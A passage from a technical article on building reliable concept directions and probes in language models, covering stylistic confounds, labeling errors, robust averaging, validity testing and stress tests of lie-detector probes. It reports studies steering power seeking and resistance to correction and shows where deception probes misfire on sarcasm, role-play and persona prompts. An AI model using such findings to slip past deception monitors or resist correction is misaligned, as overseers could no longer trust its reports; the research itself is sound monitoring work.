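They tested these classifiers on 131 new pairs that reverse the usual style. The true answers are short and plain, while the false ones open with a negation, include a hedge and run longer. For example, the false answer about juice cleanses begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A classifier had to pick the true answer in each pair, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

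When trained on all the pairs, the classifier on Llama 3.2 3B was right only 27% of the time, evidently because it relied on style more than on truth. Training on the cleaned pairs raised this to 45%, whereas random subsets of the same size averaged 24%, so the improvement depended on which pairs were removed. Cleaning significantly improved accuracy for five of the nine models. On another 131 pairs written without any reversal, it made no significant difference for any of the nine.

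Llama's 45% is still no better than guessing, so cleaning the six features did not produce a usable truth probe for these answers. The false answers are also awkwardly worded, often with two negations, which may have made them harder for a small model to process. The experiment shows that phrasing can dominate a probe, but this probably happens less often with ordinary text than the result suggests.

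The same audit takes seconds to run on a set of concept pairs, but a low AUROC doesn't guarantee a clean direction. The word "nothing" occurs in 7.7% of TruthfulQA's correct answers and in none of the incorrect ones, which on its own gives an AUROC of only 0.54. If the word shifted an activation by 10 units, it would still add 0.77 units to d. The author should therefore check the average gap in each feature as well as the classifier's score.

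AUROC scores from small sets warrant more caution. Namjoo and colleagues randomly swapped labels within pairs to measure how much AUROC varies by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.017 for 790 pairs. With 50 pairs, the standard deviation would be about 0.07, so an AUROC of 0.60 could easily occur by chance.

The author also has to decide which features belong to the concept. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* includes 994 pairs that contrast concise answers with verbose ones. A length audit of these pairs would give a very high AUROC, but matching their lengths would remove most of the contrast. Length is irrelevant to the salesperson's honesty. Hedging is harder to classify, since admitting uncertainty can be part of being honest. An author who counts hedging as part of honesty should say so in the definition and keep it in the pairs.

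### Templates for abstract and concrete words

A small experiment on Gemma 3 270M, one of Google's smallest language models, shows how much an author's templates can add to a contrast. It used ten abstract words, such as "censorship", and ten concrete ones, such as "limestone". The original prompts put each abstract word into a sentence about the nuances of a debate and each concrete word into a sentence about the components of a material, so the template always matched the word's category.

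A sparse autoencoder split each activation into reusable features, each either active or inactive. The experiment compared the features active for abstract words with those active for concrete words. Overlap is the number of features active for both divided by the number active for either, so 0 means the two categories share no active features.

| Text around the word | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The author's original templates | 0.059 |
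| The word alone | 0.154 |
| Four generic frames, such as "Tell me about limestone" | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 0.325 |

When both categories used the same generic frame, the fraction of features they shared was about three to four times as large as with the original templates. The categories remained distinguishable, so the original templates had exaggerated an existing difference. Part of the increase may be due to the number of active features, since larger sets tend to overlap more. The generic frames activated 244 to 288 features for the abstract words, compared with 90 for the original template.

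The Wikipedia figure is harder to compare with the others because its activations come from the word itself instead of the end of the text. One also cannot say how much separation 0.325 represents without knowing the overlap between two random groups of sentences about concrete things.

Changing the frames cannot reveal problems in the word list. The experiment found 75 features that favored the same category in at least four of the five frames, and about 30% of these seemed to reflect chance properties of the list. One feature responded to the letter "m", which occurred in several of the concrete words. It favored the same category in every frame because all five frames contained the same 20 words, whereas a new list would have exposed the problem.

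With 20 words and one very small model, the exact figures may not carry over to other concepts or to larger models.

### Language models as authors

Human authors get tired and take shortcuts, so a language model might write more varied texts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested this by giving three models the instructions SNLI's crowd workers had received. They then trained classifiers on the new sentences without the captions. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy; guessing would give about 33%.

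| Tested on sentences by | Trained on humans | Trained on Llama 2 | Trained on Mistral | Trained on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 72% | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| Llama 2 | 70% | 91% | 77% | 73% |
| Mistral | 65% | 70% | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 81% | 72% | 96% |

Sentences written by all three models revealed their labels more often than sentences written by people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 false sentences. A classifier trained on human sentences did better on GPT-4's sentences than on new human ones, so GPT-4 seems to share many of the human writers' habits and follow them more consistently. Many of the words that revealed a label also appeared in the prompt.

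Newer models also repeat themselves. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines low diversity in about 20,000 machine-written stories. "Lighthouse" occurs in 51% of them and the name "Elias" in 27%, and nearly all of the common stock words appear in every tested model's stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had written on Reddit in response to the same kind of prompts. The models' stories were more similar to one another than the human stories were to one another. Raising the randomness of the output or telling the models what to avoid did little to reduce this similarity.

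Repeated story elements bias a direction when they differ between the two sides, for example if the model sets frightening stories in lighthouses and calm ones in bakeries. If a frightening story and its calm partner are both about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, the lighthouse and the name cancel out. The repetition still narrows the dataset, since a thousand such pairs only cover fear in lighthouses.

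Scherbakov and colleagues raise this concern about the method of Sofroniew and colleagues, in which Claude wrote the stories for each emotion independently. They argue that the resulting directions can reflect differences in topic, register (level of formality) and plot, and that removing components found in neutral text reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 topics for every emotion, so the objection is weaker for topic than for plot and register, which their design does not hold constant.

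Their own method gives both stories the same setup, which fixes the characters and the situation. The model still chooses the wording of each story, though, so it can differ systematically between the two sides. The story cloze task had this weakness too.

Telling a model to ignore style is not enough to remove stylistic cues. For the 131 pairs without reversed style, Namjoo and colleagues instructed the model not to think about negation, hedging or length. A classifier trained on only the six surface features of the cleaned TruthfulQA still picked the true answer in 68% of these pairs.

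### Several authors and an author held out

Recruiting more authors reduces the influence of each one's personal habits, provided that each author writes the same number of texts for both sides of the contrast, but it does little about habits they share. For example, all of SNLI's workers saw the same example, and all the story cloze writers had to write an ending that didn't fit on purpose. Giving authors different examples, or none, would at least prevent the instructions from giving everyone the same style.

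Using several language models to write the sentences has the same limitation. In the table above, a classifier trained on Llama 2's sentences labeled 81% of GPT-4's correctly, so mixing the two would preserve many of the giveaways.

A researcher can check whether a direction depends on its authors' writing habits by building it from some authors' texts and testing it on others'. Geva and colleagues did this with ordinary classifiers. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, accuracy on five authors absent from the training data was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. They recommend that training and test sets never share authors.

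Geva and colleagues tested whether models score lower on a new author's examples because those examples are harder. They moved 10 to 30% of one author's examples into the training set while keeping that set the same size. Accuracy on the author's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Examples that were simply hard should have stayed hard, so the model had lacked experience with that author's language. Accuracy changed little on MultiNLI, which has many authors.

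A direction can also pass this test and still depend on its author. Scherbakov and colleagues used two language models to write their stories, then built each direction from one model's stories and tested it on the other's. The median AUROC was between 0.993 and 0.998, but the directions built from the two models' stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87, an angle of roughly 30 degrees. Directions built from random halves of the full dataset had a cosine above 0.99, so chance explains very little of this difference.

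The concept was strong enough in these stories that a direction 30 degrees off could still sort them, but the difference might matter on texts that express the concept more weakly. A researcher should therefore report the cosine between authors alongside the AUROC. A cosine of 0.87 implies, by the formula for two independent authors, that the combined direction has a cosine of about 0.96 with the direction that an unlimited number of similar authors would give.

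A direction that stabilizes quickly is no less likely to reflect the author's phrasing, because a consistent difference in phrasing helps a direction stabilize just as a consistent difference in meaning does. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the directions that stabilized with the fewest stories tended to come from pairs whose two sides used the most different words. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation between similar vocabulary and slow stabilization was about 0.65.

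### Rewriting, pruning and surface baselines

When an audit of a concept dataset finds a gap, the author can usually rewrite the texts. For benchmarks, Namjoo and colleagues prefer pruning to rewriting because someone would have to fact-check every rewritten answer. A sentence about an angry traveler has no facts to check, but readers should still confirm that it conveys anger.

Rewriting works best when it targets a specific cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a language model to write new inference examples in which a suspicious phrase appears with the opposite label. The phrase "nobody is" always occurred with the same label in the original data, but it occurs equally often with two opposite labels in the balanced test set. This method guarantees balance only for the phrases it targets, and the language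 model introduces its own phrasing patterns into the new sentences.

Having a model rephrase everything in a uniform style is less reliable. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified with 97% accuracy which of five chatbots had written a text. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. If one model writes all the positive texts and another all the negative ones, a uniform rewrite will probably leave enough traces to tell the two sets apart.

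The author can fix the three pairs about honesty more neatly by stating the facts before each answer and using the same two answers in both situations.

| What the coat's label says | Answer | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Waterproof | Yes, it keeps out heavy rain. | Yes |
| Waterproof | No, it probably won't keep out heavy rain. | No |
| Splashproof only | No, it probably won't keep out heavy rain. | Yes |
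| Splashproof only | Yes, it keeps out heavy rain. | No |

Each answer appears once as honest and once as dishonest, so the honest and dishonest sets match exactly in length, negation, hedging and opening. A classifier that sees only the answers cannot beat chance. The label's wording is also balanced. The sets therefore differ only in the relation between the label and the answer, which is close to what the author wanted to study. This method works only for concepts that depend on such a relation. For example, changing only the preceding sentence usually cannot make a sentence about a furious traveler calm.

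Pruning is useful when there are many spare pairs, as with machine-written sets, or when the texts come from real messages that the author doesn't want to alter. It can only equalize features that someone has listed, and Xenos and colleagues note that hidden imbalances can remain even after explicit balancing. But a broader filter may not do better on the known cues. Namjoo and colleagues compared Audit-Prune with AFLite, which removes the examples that are easiest for a classifier to predict from sentence embeddings, vectors a separate model computes to represent whole sentences. With 476 pairs left after each method, the six features had an AUROC of 0.603 for AFLite and 0.528 for Audit-Prune.

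However the author edits the texts, a probe's score should be compared with those of classifiers that use only the wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes on Llama 3.1 8B with separate classifiers based on word counts, short word sequences, and sentence embeddings. All of them predict what kinds of capability a user's request requires. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes identified the targeted property 79% of the time, while the word-sequence and embedding classifiers did so about 62% of the time.

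If wording and meaning agree on every test item, a perfect probe and a perfect word counter get the same score. A probe that scores slightly higher than a word counter on these items may only be reading the same cues more accurately. An author can check whether a probe detects meaning or wording by setting aside some pairs that reverse the usual phrasing, such as one in which a salesperson disparages a waterproof coat.

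## What labeling errors do to the direction

Even perfectly matched texts give a poor direction if some are mislabeled. Some errors are slips, such as clicking the wrong button, and could happen on any text. Others have a common cause, such as an author who marks every formal refusal as honest, so they occur on similar texts. Slips mostly shorten the direction, but errors with a common cause can also change where it points.

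### Random slips

Suppose someone swaps the two labels in a randomly chosen fraction e of the pairs. The correct pairs still contribute d on average, and the swapped ones contribute −d, so the expected difference in means is

(1 − e)·d + e·(−d) = (1 − 2e)·d

If a random 20% of the pairs have their labels swapped, the direction d shrinks to 60% of its length but still points the same way. Any confounds in d shrink by the same factor, so random errors neither add nor remove confounds.

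Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *An Average Classification Algorithm*, derive the same factor. They prove that, with unlimited data, a classifier based on the difference in means gives the same answers as it would with correct labels if fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A researcher steering with the shortened direction can multiply it by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, to restore its length.

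With limited data, slips do reduce accuracy, because they shrink d but not the chance variation around it. In the earlier example where the variance T of the pair differences was ten times D², 100 correct pairs gave an expected cosine of about 0.95. Swapping 20% of them lowers it to about 0.88, and getting back to 0.95 takes about 2.8 times as many pairs (1/0.6²).

Trained probes do not have the same guarantee. Logistic regression and similar methods penalize confident mistakes heavily, so a few mislabeled texts can have a large influence. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) discusses a proof by Long and Servedio that random label errors, however rare, can make such methods do no better than guessing. The proof uses a specially constructed example, so it does not show that this usually happens. Strong regularization, a penalty that keeps the probe's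 weights small, restores the guarantee by making the trained probe behave like a difference in means.

### Errors with a common cause

Suppose a dataset contains 100 honest and 100 dishonest answers from a company, with half of each written formally. Twenty of the formal dishonest answers are refusals such as "We regret that no further records are available", although more records exist. The labeler thinks these refusals are sincere and labels them honest.

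| | Formal, honest | Informal, honest | Formal, dishonest | Informal, dishonest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled honest | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Labeled dishonest | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The gap between the two labeled sets is now

honesty: 100/120 − 0/80 = 0.83

formality: 70/120 − 30/80 = 0.21

With correct labels, the honesty gap would be 1 and the formality gap 0. If honesty and formality change an activation equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, the direction turns by about 14 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.21/0.83. If none of the other answers is a refusal, there is also a refusal gap of 20/120, or 0.17. If refusal has an equally strong effect, perpendicular to the other two, the total turn is about 18 degrees.

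If the 20 errors had fallen on dishonest answers at random, the honesty gap would still be 0.83, but the expected formality gap would be zero. As with any confound, labeling more answers by the same mistaken rule would not remove the formality gap.

Matched pairs partly prevent this problem. Suppose the dataset had 100 pairs, with both answers formal in 50 and both informal in the other 50, and the labeler swapped the labels in 20 of the formal pairs. Each side would still contain 50 formal answers, so there would be no formality gap. The honesty gap would fall to 0.6, and most of it would come from the informal pairs, because the 20 swapped formal pairs would cancel 20 of the 30 correct ones. The direction would turn only if the model represents honesty differently in formal and informal answers.

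Labeling errors with a common cause can also go undetected when the test data contain them too. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated 3,000 examples with known labels and then added the mistakes of an imaginary labeler. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the flawed examples and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the flawed labels and once against the true ones. When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the flawed ones. When the labeler overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and if the overuse was frequent enough, the network scored higher against the flawed labels than against the true ones.

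### Corrupting a steering dataset on purpose

Anderson and colleagues tested how much corruption steering can withstand. They used three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) and six behaviors, including power seeking, wealth seeking and resistance to correction, with 800 training pairs for each behavior. They corrupted up to 40% of the pairs in one of three ways:

- replacing the texts with random characters of similar length in tokens
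- swapping the two labels
- substituting pairs written for one of the other behaviors

The substituted pairs are a useful model of labeling errors that share a cause, because they all shift the direction the same way. For example, a labeler who treats any wish for money as a wish for power would put wealth-seeking pairs into a power-seeking dataset.

The formula that van Rooyen and colleagues give for partly replaced data predicts what each kind of corruption should do. If a fraction e of the pairs has an average difference of q instead of d, the result is

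(1 − e)·d + e·q

For random text, q is close to zero because both sides receive the same kind of gibberish. For swapped labels, q is −d, and for another behavior, it is that behavior's direction. The table applies the formula to two cosines that Anderson and colleagues measured between behaviors, assuming the two directions are equally long. In the table, "length" means the part that still lies along the original direction.

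| Corruption | 20% of pairs | 40% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | Length 0.80, no turn | Length 0.60, no turn |
| Swapped labels | Length 0.60, no turn | Length 0.20, no turn |
| Opposed behavior (cosine −0.67) | Length 0.67, turn of 13° | Length 0.33, turn of 42° |
| Similar behavior (cosine 0.80) | Length 0.96, turn of 7° | Length 0.92, turn of 15° |

The experiments largely followed this pattern. Random text shortened the direction, barely changed its angle and usually had little effect on steering. Swapped labels shortened it much more, again with almost no change in angle. For most behaviors, steering became clearly worse once more than 20% of the pairs were swapped. The researchers had chosen the steering strength on clean data and kept it fixed, so they could have avoided much of this loss by increasing the strength to compensate for the shorter direction.

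Only pairs from another behavior consistently turned the direction. Pairs from an opposed behavior weakened steering toward the intended behavior and usually strengthened the opposed one, though not in some tests on Mistral and OLMo. Pairs from a similar behavior had smaller effects and sometimes improved steering toward the intended behavior, but they still added a bias toward the similar one.

Steering mostly still worked when 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Training on ten times as many pairs (8,068) made the results vary less between runs but did not reduce the damage from corruption.

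### Robust averages

Anderson and colleagues also tried to repair the direction by replacing the two ordinary averages with robust ones, which limit the influence of unusual points. The most successful method comes from *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (Lee and Valiant, 2022). It makes a rough estimate of the center, removes a set number of the points farthest from it, and averages the rest.

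Steering with the robust direction was indistinguishable from steering with a direction built from only the clean pairs, with up to 30% random text. With swapped labels, the two were close except at 40%. The robust method recovered much of the direction's lost length but did not improve its angle, which had hardly changed. It also removed most of the effect of pairs from an opposed behavior.

Pairs from a similar behavior were harder to remove. In one test, the researchers mixed power-seeking pairs into wealth-seeking data, and the robust direction was closer to power seeking than the ordinary difference in means was. The method had apparently discarded valid wealth-seeking texts as outliers.

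Distance from the center is a weak sign of a labeling error. If T is again ten times D² and the texts vary independently, a correctly labeled text typically lies about √5 × D, or 2.24D, from the true center of its set. A mislabeled one lies about √6 × D, or 2.45D, away, which is only about 10% farther. Many of the texts beyond any cut-off will therefore be correctly labeled but unusual.

Errors with a common cause can be even harder to spot. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, describe a tight cluster of bad points that lies no farther from the center than ordinary points do. In 4,096 dimensions, points from a standard normal distribution lie about √4096 = 64 units from their mean. A cluster at that distance that makes up 10% of the data moves the average by about 6.4 units. Chance typically moves an average of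 800 points by only 2.3 units.

Some robust methods are designed to detect this kind of cluster by the extra spread it causes in one direction. On the steering data, however, they often detected no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the activations are too far from a normal distribution, and that having more dimensions than examples makes the problem worse.

### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

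Another kind of repair changes the activations before averaging them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into tens of thousands of features. They score each feature by how well it separates the labeled sets:

s = |mean(positive) − mean(negative)| / (variance(positive) + variance(negative))

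They multiply the k highest-scoring features by a number between 10 and 100, leave the others unchanged, rebuild the activations and calculate the direction from them.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured how many more of 50 responses showed the desired behavior with steering than without it. For difference in means, denoising raised this difference from 20% to 36% for political speech, and by 2 to 6 percentage points for the other five concepts. Each response is worth 2 points, so those five gains are only one to three responses each. The researchers also tried seven values of k, five multipliers and many steering strengths. Trying that many settings could produce such small gains by chance, unless the settings were chosen using separate prompts.

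The method depends on the labels being right, because it uses them to decide which features are noise. In the example of the company's answers, suppose one feature is 1 for honest answers and 0 for dishonest ones, and another is 1 for formal answers and 0 for informal ones. Under the flawed labels, honesty scores 6.0 and formality 0.44, while a feature equally common in both sets scores zero. Since k ran as high as 50,000, the selection could easily include both honesty and formality. Both would then grow by the same factor, and the ratio of formality to honesty in the direction would not change.

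*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) instead uses written explanations of the features to decide which ones are irrelevant, and subtracts those from the direction. This could remove formality even if the labels favor it, as long as the explanations are accurate. But an explanation can miss what a feature detects. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

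They also flipped up to half of the labels at random in 113 datasets. On average, probes trained on selected autoencoder features did no better than logistic regression on the original activations. This gives little reason to expect autoencoder features alone to protect against labeling errors, though it does not directly test the method of Zhao and colleagues, which keeps all the features and amplifies only some.

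### Why successful steering does not validate a probe

Anderson and colleagues also turned directions by known amounts, using artificial activations rather than changes to the texts. Steering weakened as the angle grew, but results varied widely, and moderate turns sometimes improved it. They conclude that steering works within a cone of directions around the original one. Successful steering therefore shows only that a direction lies somewhere in that cone, which is too imprecise for measuring a concept.

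Suppose honesty changes an activation by 1 unit and formality by 2. With the 20 mislabeled refusals, the direction contains 0.83 units of honesty and 2 × 0.208 = 0.42 units of formality. Its cosine with honesty is 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. Steering with it would probably still make the model more honest.

Used as a probe, the same direction gives an informal honest answer 0.83 × 1 = 0.83 points and a formal lie 0.417 × 2 = 0.83 points. A company that wanted to detect dishonest replies could not use these scores to tell the two apart.

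Steering with this direction would also make the model more formal, but a test that measures only honesty would not detect this. Anderson and colleagues similarly warn that an added trait may go unnoticed because steering toward the intended one still works. A test of general ability would not help much either, since corrupting the steering data made little difference to the models' scores on 100 questions covering many subjects.

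### Blind relabeling and Cohen's kappa

To find labeling errors, a second person can relabel the texts without seeing the original labels or any results from the model. This person should have the written definition of the concept and any facts the labels depend on, such as whether the company's records exist. Showing the texts one at a time in random order is better, because someone who sees both texts in a pair knows that one must be positive and only has to guess which.

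The share of texts on which two people agree can be misleading, since they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the second person labels all 200 company answers correctly. The two people agree on 100 honest and 80 dishonest answers, so observed agreement is 0.9. The first person labeled 60% of the answers honest, and the second labeled 50% honest. If they had chosen labels independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

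The labels here turn the direction by 14 degrees even though their kappa is 0.8, which many researchers have treated as a guarantee of good data. Twenty errors spread at random over the dishonest answers would give the same kappa without turning the direction. Reidsma and Carletta found that when the relationship the network had to learn was weak, an overused label could inflate test scores even with a kappa above 0.8. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two people can share the same prejudice, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. If the second person had also believed the refusals, kappa would have been 1.

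The pattern of the disagreements is more informative. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two people disagree and testing whether one person's labels predict the other's. This test doesn't work for a concept with only two labels, because when two people disagree, one person's label determines the other's. The researcher can instead count disagreements by formality, topic, length and author. In the example, the two people disagree on 20 of the 100 formal answers and none of the informal ones. If the disagreements were randomly distributed, the chance of all 20 being formal would be less than one in a million.

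Language models can relabel large datasets cheaply, but they make mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The models' majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels, while native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13%. Some of the labels the models rejected may therefore have been correct, so a person still needs to review a sample of them.

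### Pairs that point the wrong way

Researchers can also use the activations to choose which pairs to reread. For each pair, they compute a direction without that pair, then take the dot product of that direction with the pair's difference (positive minus negative). A negative result means that the text labeled negative scores higher, as expected if the labels were swapped. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered the problem with CoLA similarly, by reading sentences that a single autoencoder feature marked as ungrammatical but that were labeled grammatical in the dataset. They later found that ordinary logistic regression could also identify such sentences.

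Many of the pairs this check flags will be correctly labeled. Suppose 10 of 200 pairs have swapped labels, and the differences between the two texts in correctly labeled pairs average D along the direction, with a standard deviation of 0.6D. About 95% of the swapped pairs (nine or ten) will then point the wrong way, but so will about 5% of the 190 correct pairs (about nine).

The correctly labeled pairs among those flagged may be the hardest and most useful examples, such as one in which a furious character speaks with icy politeness. Deleting them would bias the set, just as selecting items by their results does. The researcher should instead mix the flagged pairs with some unflagged ones, give them all to a blind reader, and correct only the labels that the reader rejects.

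The unflagged pairs matter because the check can miss errors that share a cause. When the model represents formality twice as strongly as honesty, the 20 mislabeled refusals score exactly the same as the informal honest answers, so their scores don't reveal the errors. The researcher can find such errors only by having someone relabel a random sample of all the texts.

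## Testing what the direction responds to

Even with correct labels and well-matched texts, a direction can respond to something other than the concept. To check for this, a researcher has to test the direction on new texts written for that purpose. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, whose scores may not reflect the trait named in the test's title.

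### Convergent and discriminant validity

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) asked for evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not agree too closely.

One of their examples is a test of social intelligence that failed on both counts. Its subtests for remembering names and faces, sense of humor, and recognizing mental states correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with a subtest of general mental alertness that used a similar task. The scores gave no evidence of a social ability separate from general mental alertness.

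Campbell and Fiske explain such results by treating every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend on both the trait and the way of measuring it. When schoolchildren rated one another, their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

A concept direction likewise combines a concept with a way of writing about it. An author could separate the two by building one direction for anger and one for fear from short templates, then building both again from longer scenes. Suppose the two anger directions have a cosine of 0.40, while anger and fear have a cosine of 0.70 when both come from templates and 0.35 when one comes from templates and the other from scenes. Using templates for both directions then raises the cosine by 0.35, but using the same emotion for both raises it by only 0.05.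 These would be poor anger directions, even if each one classified new texts in its own style well.

### Four kinds of test text

A simpler test crosses the concept with one suspect cue, such as the word "furious" for anger. The scores below are invented averages for three directions.

| Kind of text | Example | Good | Mixed | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, with the word | I'm furious that you lost my parcel. | 10 | 10 | 10 |
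| Anger, without the word | That's the third parcel you've lost. Don't bother apologizing. | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| No anger, with the word | The crowd loved the furious pace of the final. | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Neither | The parcel came on Tuesday. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test set contained only the first and last kinds, all three directions would sort it perfectly. The second kind tests convergent validity, because the concept appears in a new form. The third tests discriminant validity, because it contains only what usually accompanies the concept, without the concept itself. Keeman's vivid texts about machinery serve the same purpose for vividness.

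To measure the effect of anger, the researcher averages its effects with and without the word. For the bad direction, this is ((10 − 6) + (4 − 0))/2 = 4 points. The effect of the word is ((10 − 4) + (6 − 0))/2 = 6 points, so the bad direction responds more to the word than to anger. For the good direction, anger adds 9 points and the word adds 1.

An AUROC is not enough even when all four kinds of text are present. The mixed direction scores every angry text above every calm one, so its AUROC is 1, yet the word moves its score two-thirds as far as anger does. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives the general rule that a score of T + αN ranks the texts perfectly for any α between 0 and 1, where T is 1 when the concept is present and N is 1 when the cue is present.

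Klein tested this on restaurant reviews, using probes for a reviewer's opinion of the service. In the training data, opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Changing only the opinion of the food moved the probes' service scores on Qwen 2.5 7B by 54 to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. This range covers the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

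Klein then chose the probe that did best on reviews where the two opinions conflicted, rather than the one with the best overall AUROC. This reduced the average influence of food from 69% to 54%. Training on balanced data reduced it much more, to between 2% and 28% among the most accurate probes.

Klein also compared negation, which is more common in negative than in positive reviews of ordinary products, with words such as "I" and "my", which are equally common in both. When Klein made each cue agree with the label in 90% of the training data, the probes relied on the first-person words at least as much as on negation. A dataset author's accidental habit can therefore mislead a probe as much as a cue that normally accompanies the concept.

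### False statements that deceive nobody

Researchers have given deception probes several tests of the third kind, in which the things that usually accompany a lie are present but the lie is absent. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehavior by AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes that other researchers had built for Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

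The new texts were all harmless. In one sarcastic text, the model calls the Mona Lisa an "utterly-unknown masterpiece". In one recital, it plays an actor rehearsing a student's excuse about his grandmother's surgery. The table shows how often each probe wrongly classified these texts as deceptive.

| Harmless setting | Probe trained on instructions | Probe trained on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of wrong answers, counterfactuals, recital | 87 to 100% | 87 to 100% |
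| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% | Below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intention to deceive, and suggest that the probes respond instead to role-play, false information, or deception as a topic. The low rates for paraphrases and translations count against the last explanation, since those texts also repeat characters' lies. But the published examples also include the model's own honest comments on its paraphrase or translation, so averaging over the whole response may have diluted the lie's effect. The alien texts may be easier for another reason, since the alien in the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country.

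A false-positive rate also depends on the cut-off. If recitals scored 8 and real lies scored 12, a cut-off of 5 would make every recital a false positive, even though the probe scored every lie higher than every recital. A fairer test would include a matching lie for each harmless text. For the recital, the student could tell the same story about his grandmother to a teacher who believes it.

### Eight lie detectors and their training data

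von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked three models factual questions under an ordinary system prompt and under 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly as itself and wrongly in character, then tested eight earlier probes on the answers.

They count a persona's false statement as a lie because it contradicts what the model says by default. Gupta and colleagues count the medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest. A probe that fit one definition perfectly would therefore fail the other test, so anyone building a dataset has to decide first whether the concept is falsehood or intent to deceive.

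In the first test, every true answer followed the ordinary prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt alone. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt and retested the probes. The table gives the AUROC values, including those for a chat version of one earlier probe and the researchers' new probe.

| Training data | Llama 3.3 70B, different prompts | Llama 3.3 70B, same prompt | Gemma 3 27B, same prompt | Gemma 4 31B, same prompt |
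|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in a chat, plus forced wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| True and dishonest replies to the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.751 | 0.838 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| True and false facts alone | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.823 | 0.626 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.201 | 0.547 |
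| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| "Did you lie?" after an instructed answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.116 | 0.916 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.500 | 0.471 |

Only two kinds of training data gave an AUROC of at least 0.90 on all three models when the prompt was the same. One pairs a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same conversation, so nothing before the reply can reveal the label. The other is the researchers' own and adds questions where obedience conflicts with truth. For example, one prompt tells the model to always answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both answers and label "Yes" as the honest one. Probes trained on data that used instructions to be honest or dishonest generalized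 much less reliably.

The new training data do not fully balance obedience, because only a third of them contain a forced wrong answer. In the rest, the model has to state a fact, so the true statement is also the obedient one. If obedience had the same effect throughout, a difference in means would retain a third of that effect (2/3 − 1/3). The new probe is a logistic regression, which can give obedience little weight because relying on it would misclassify the forced answers.

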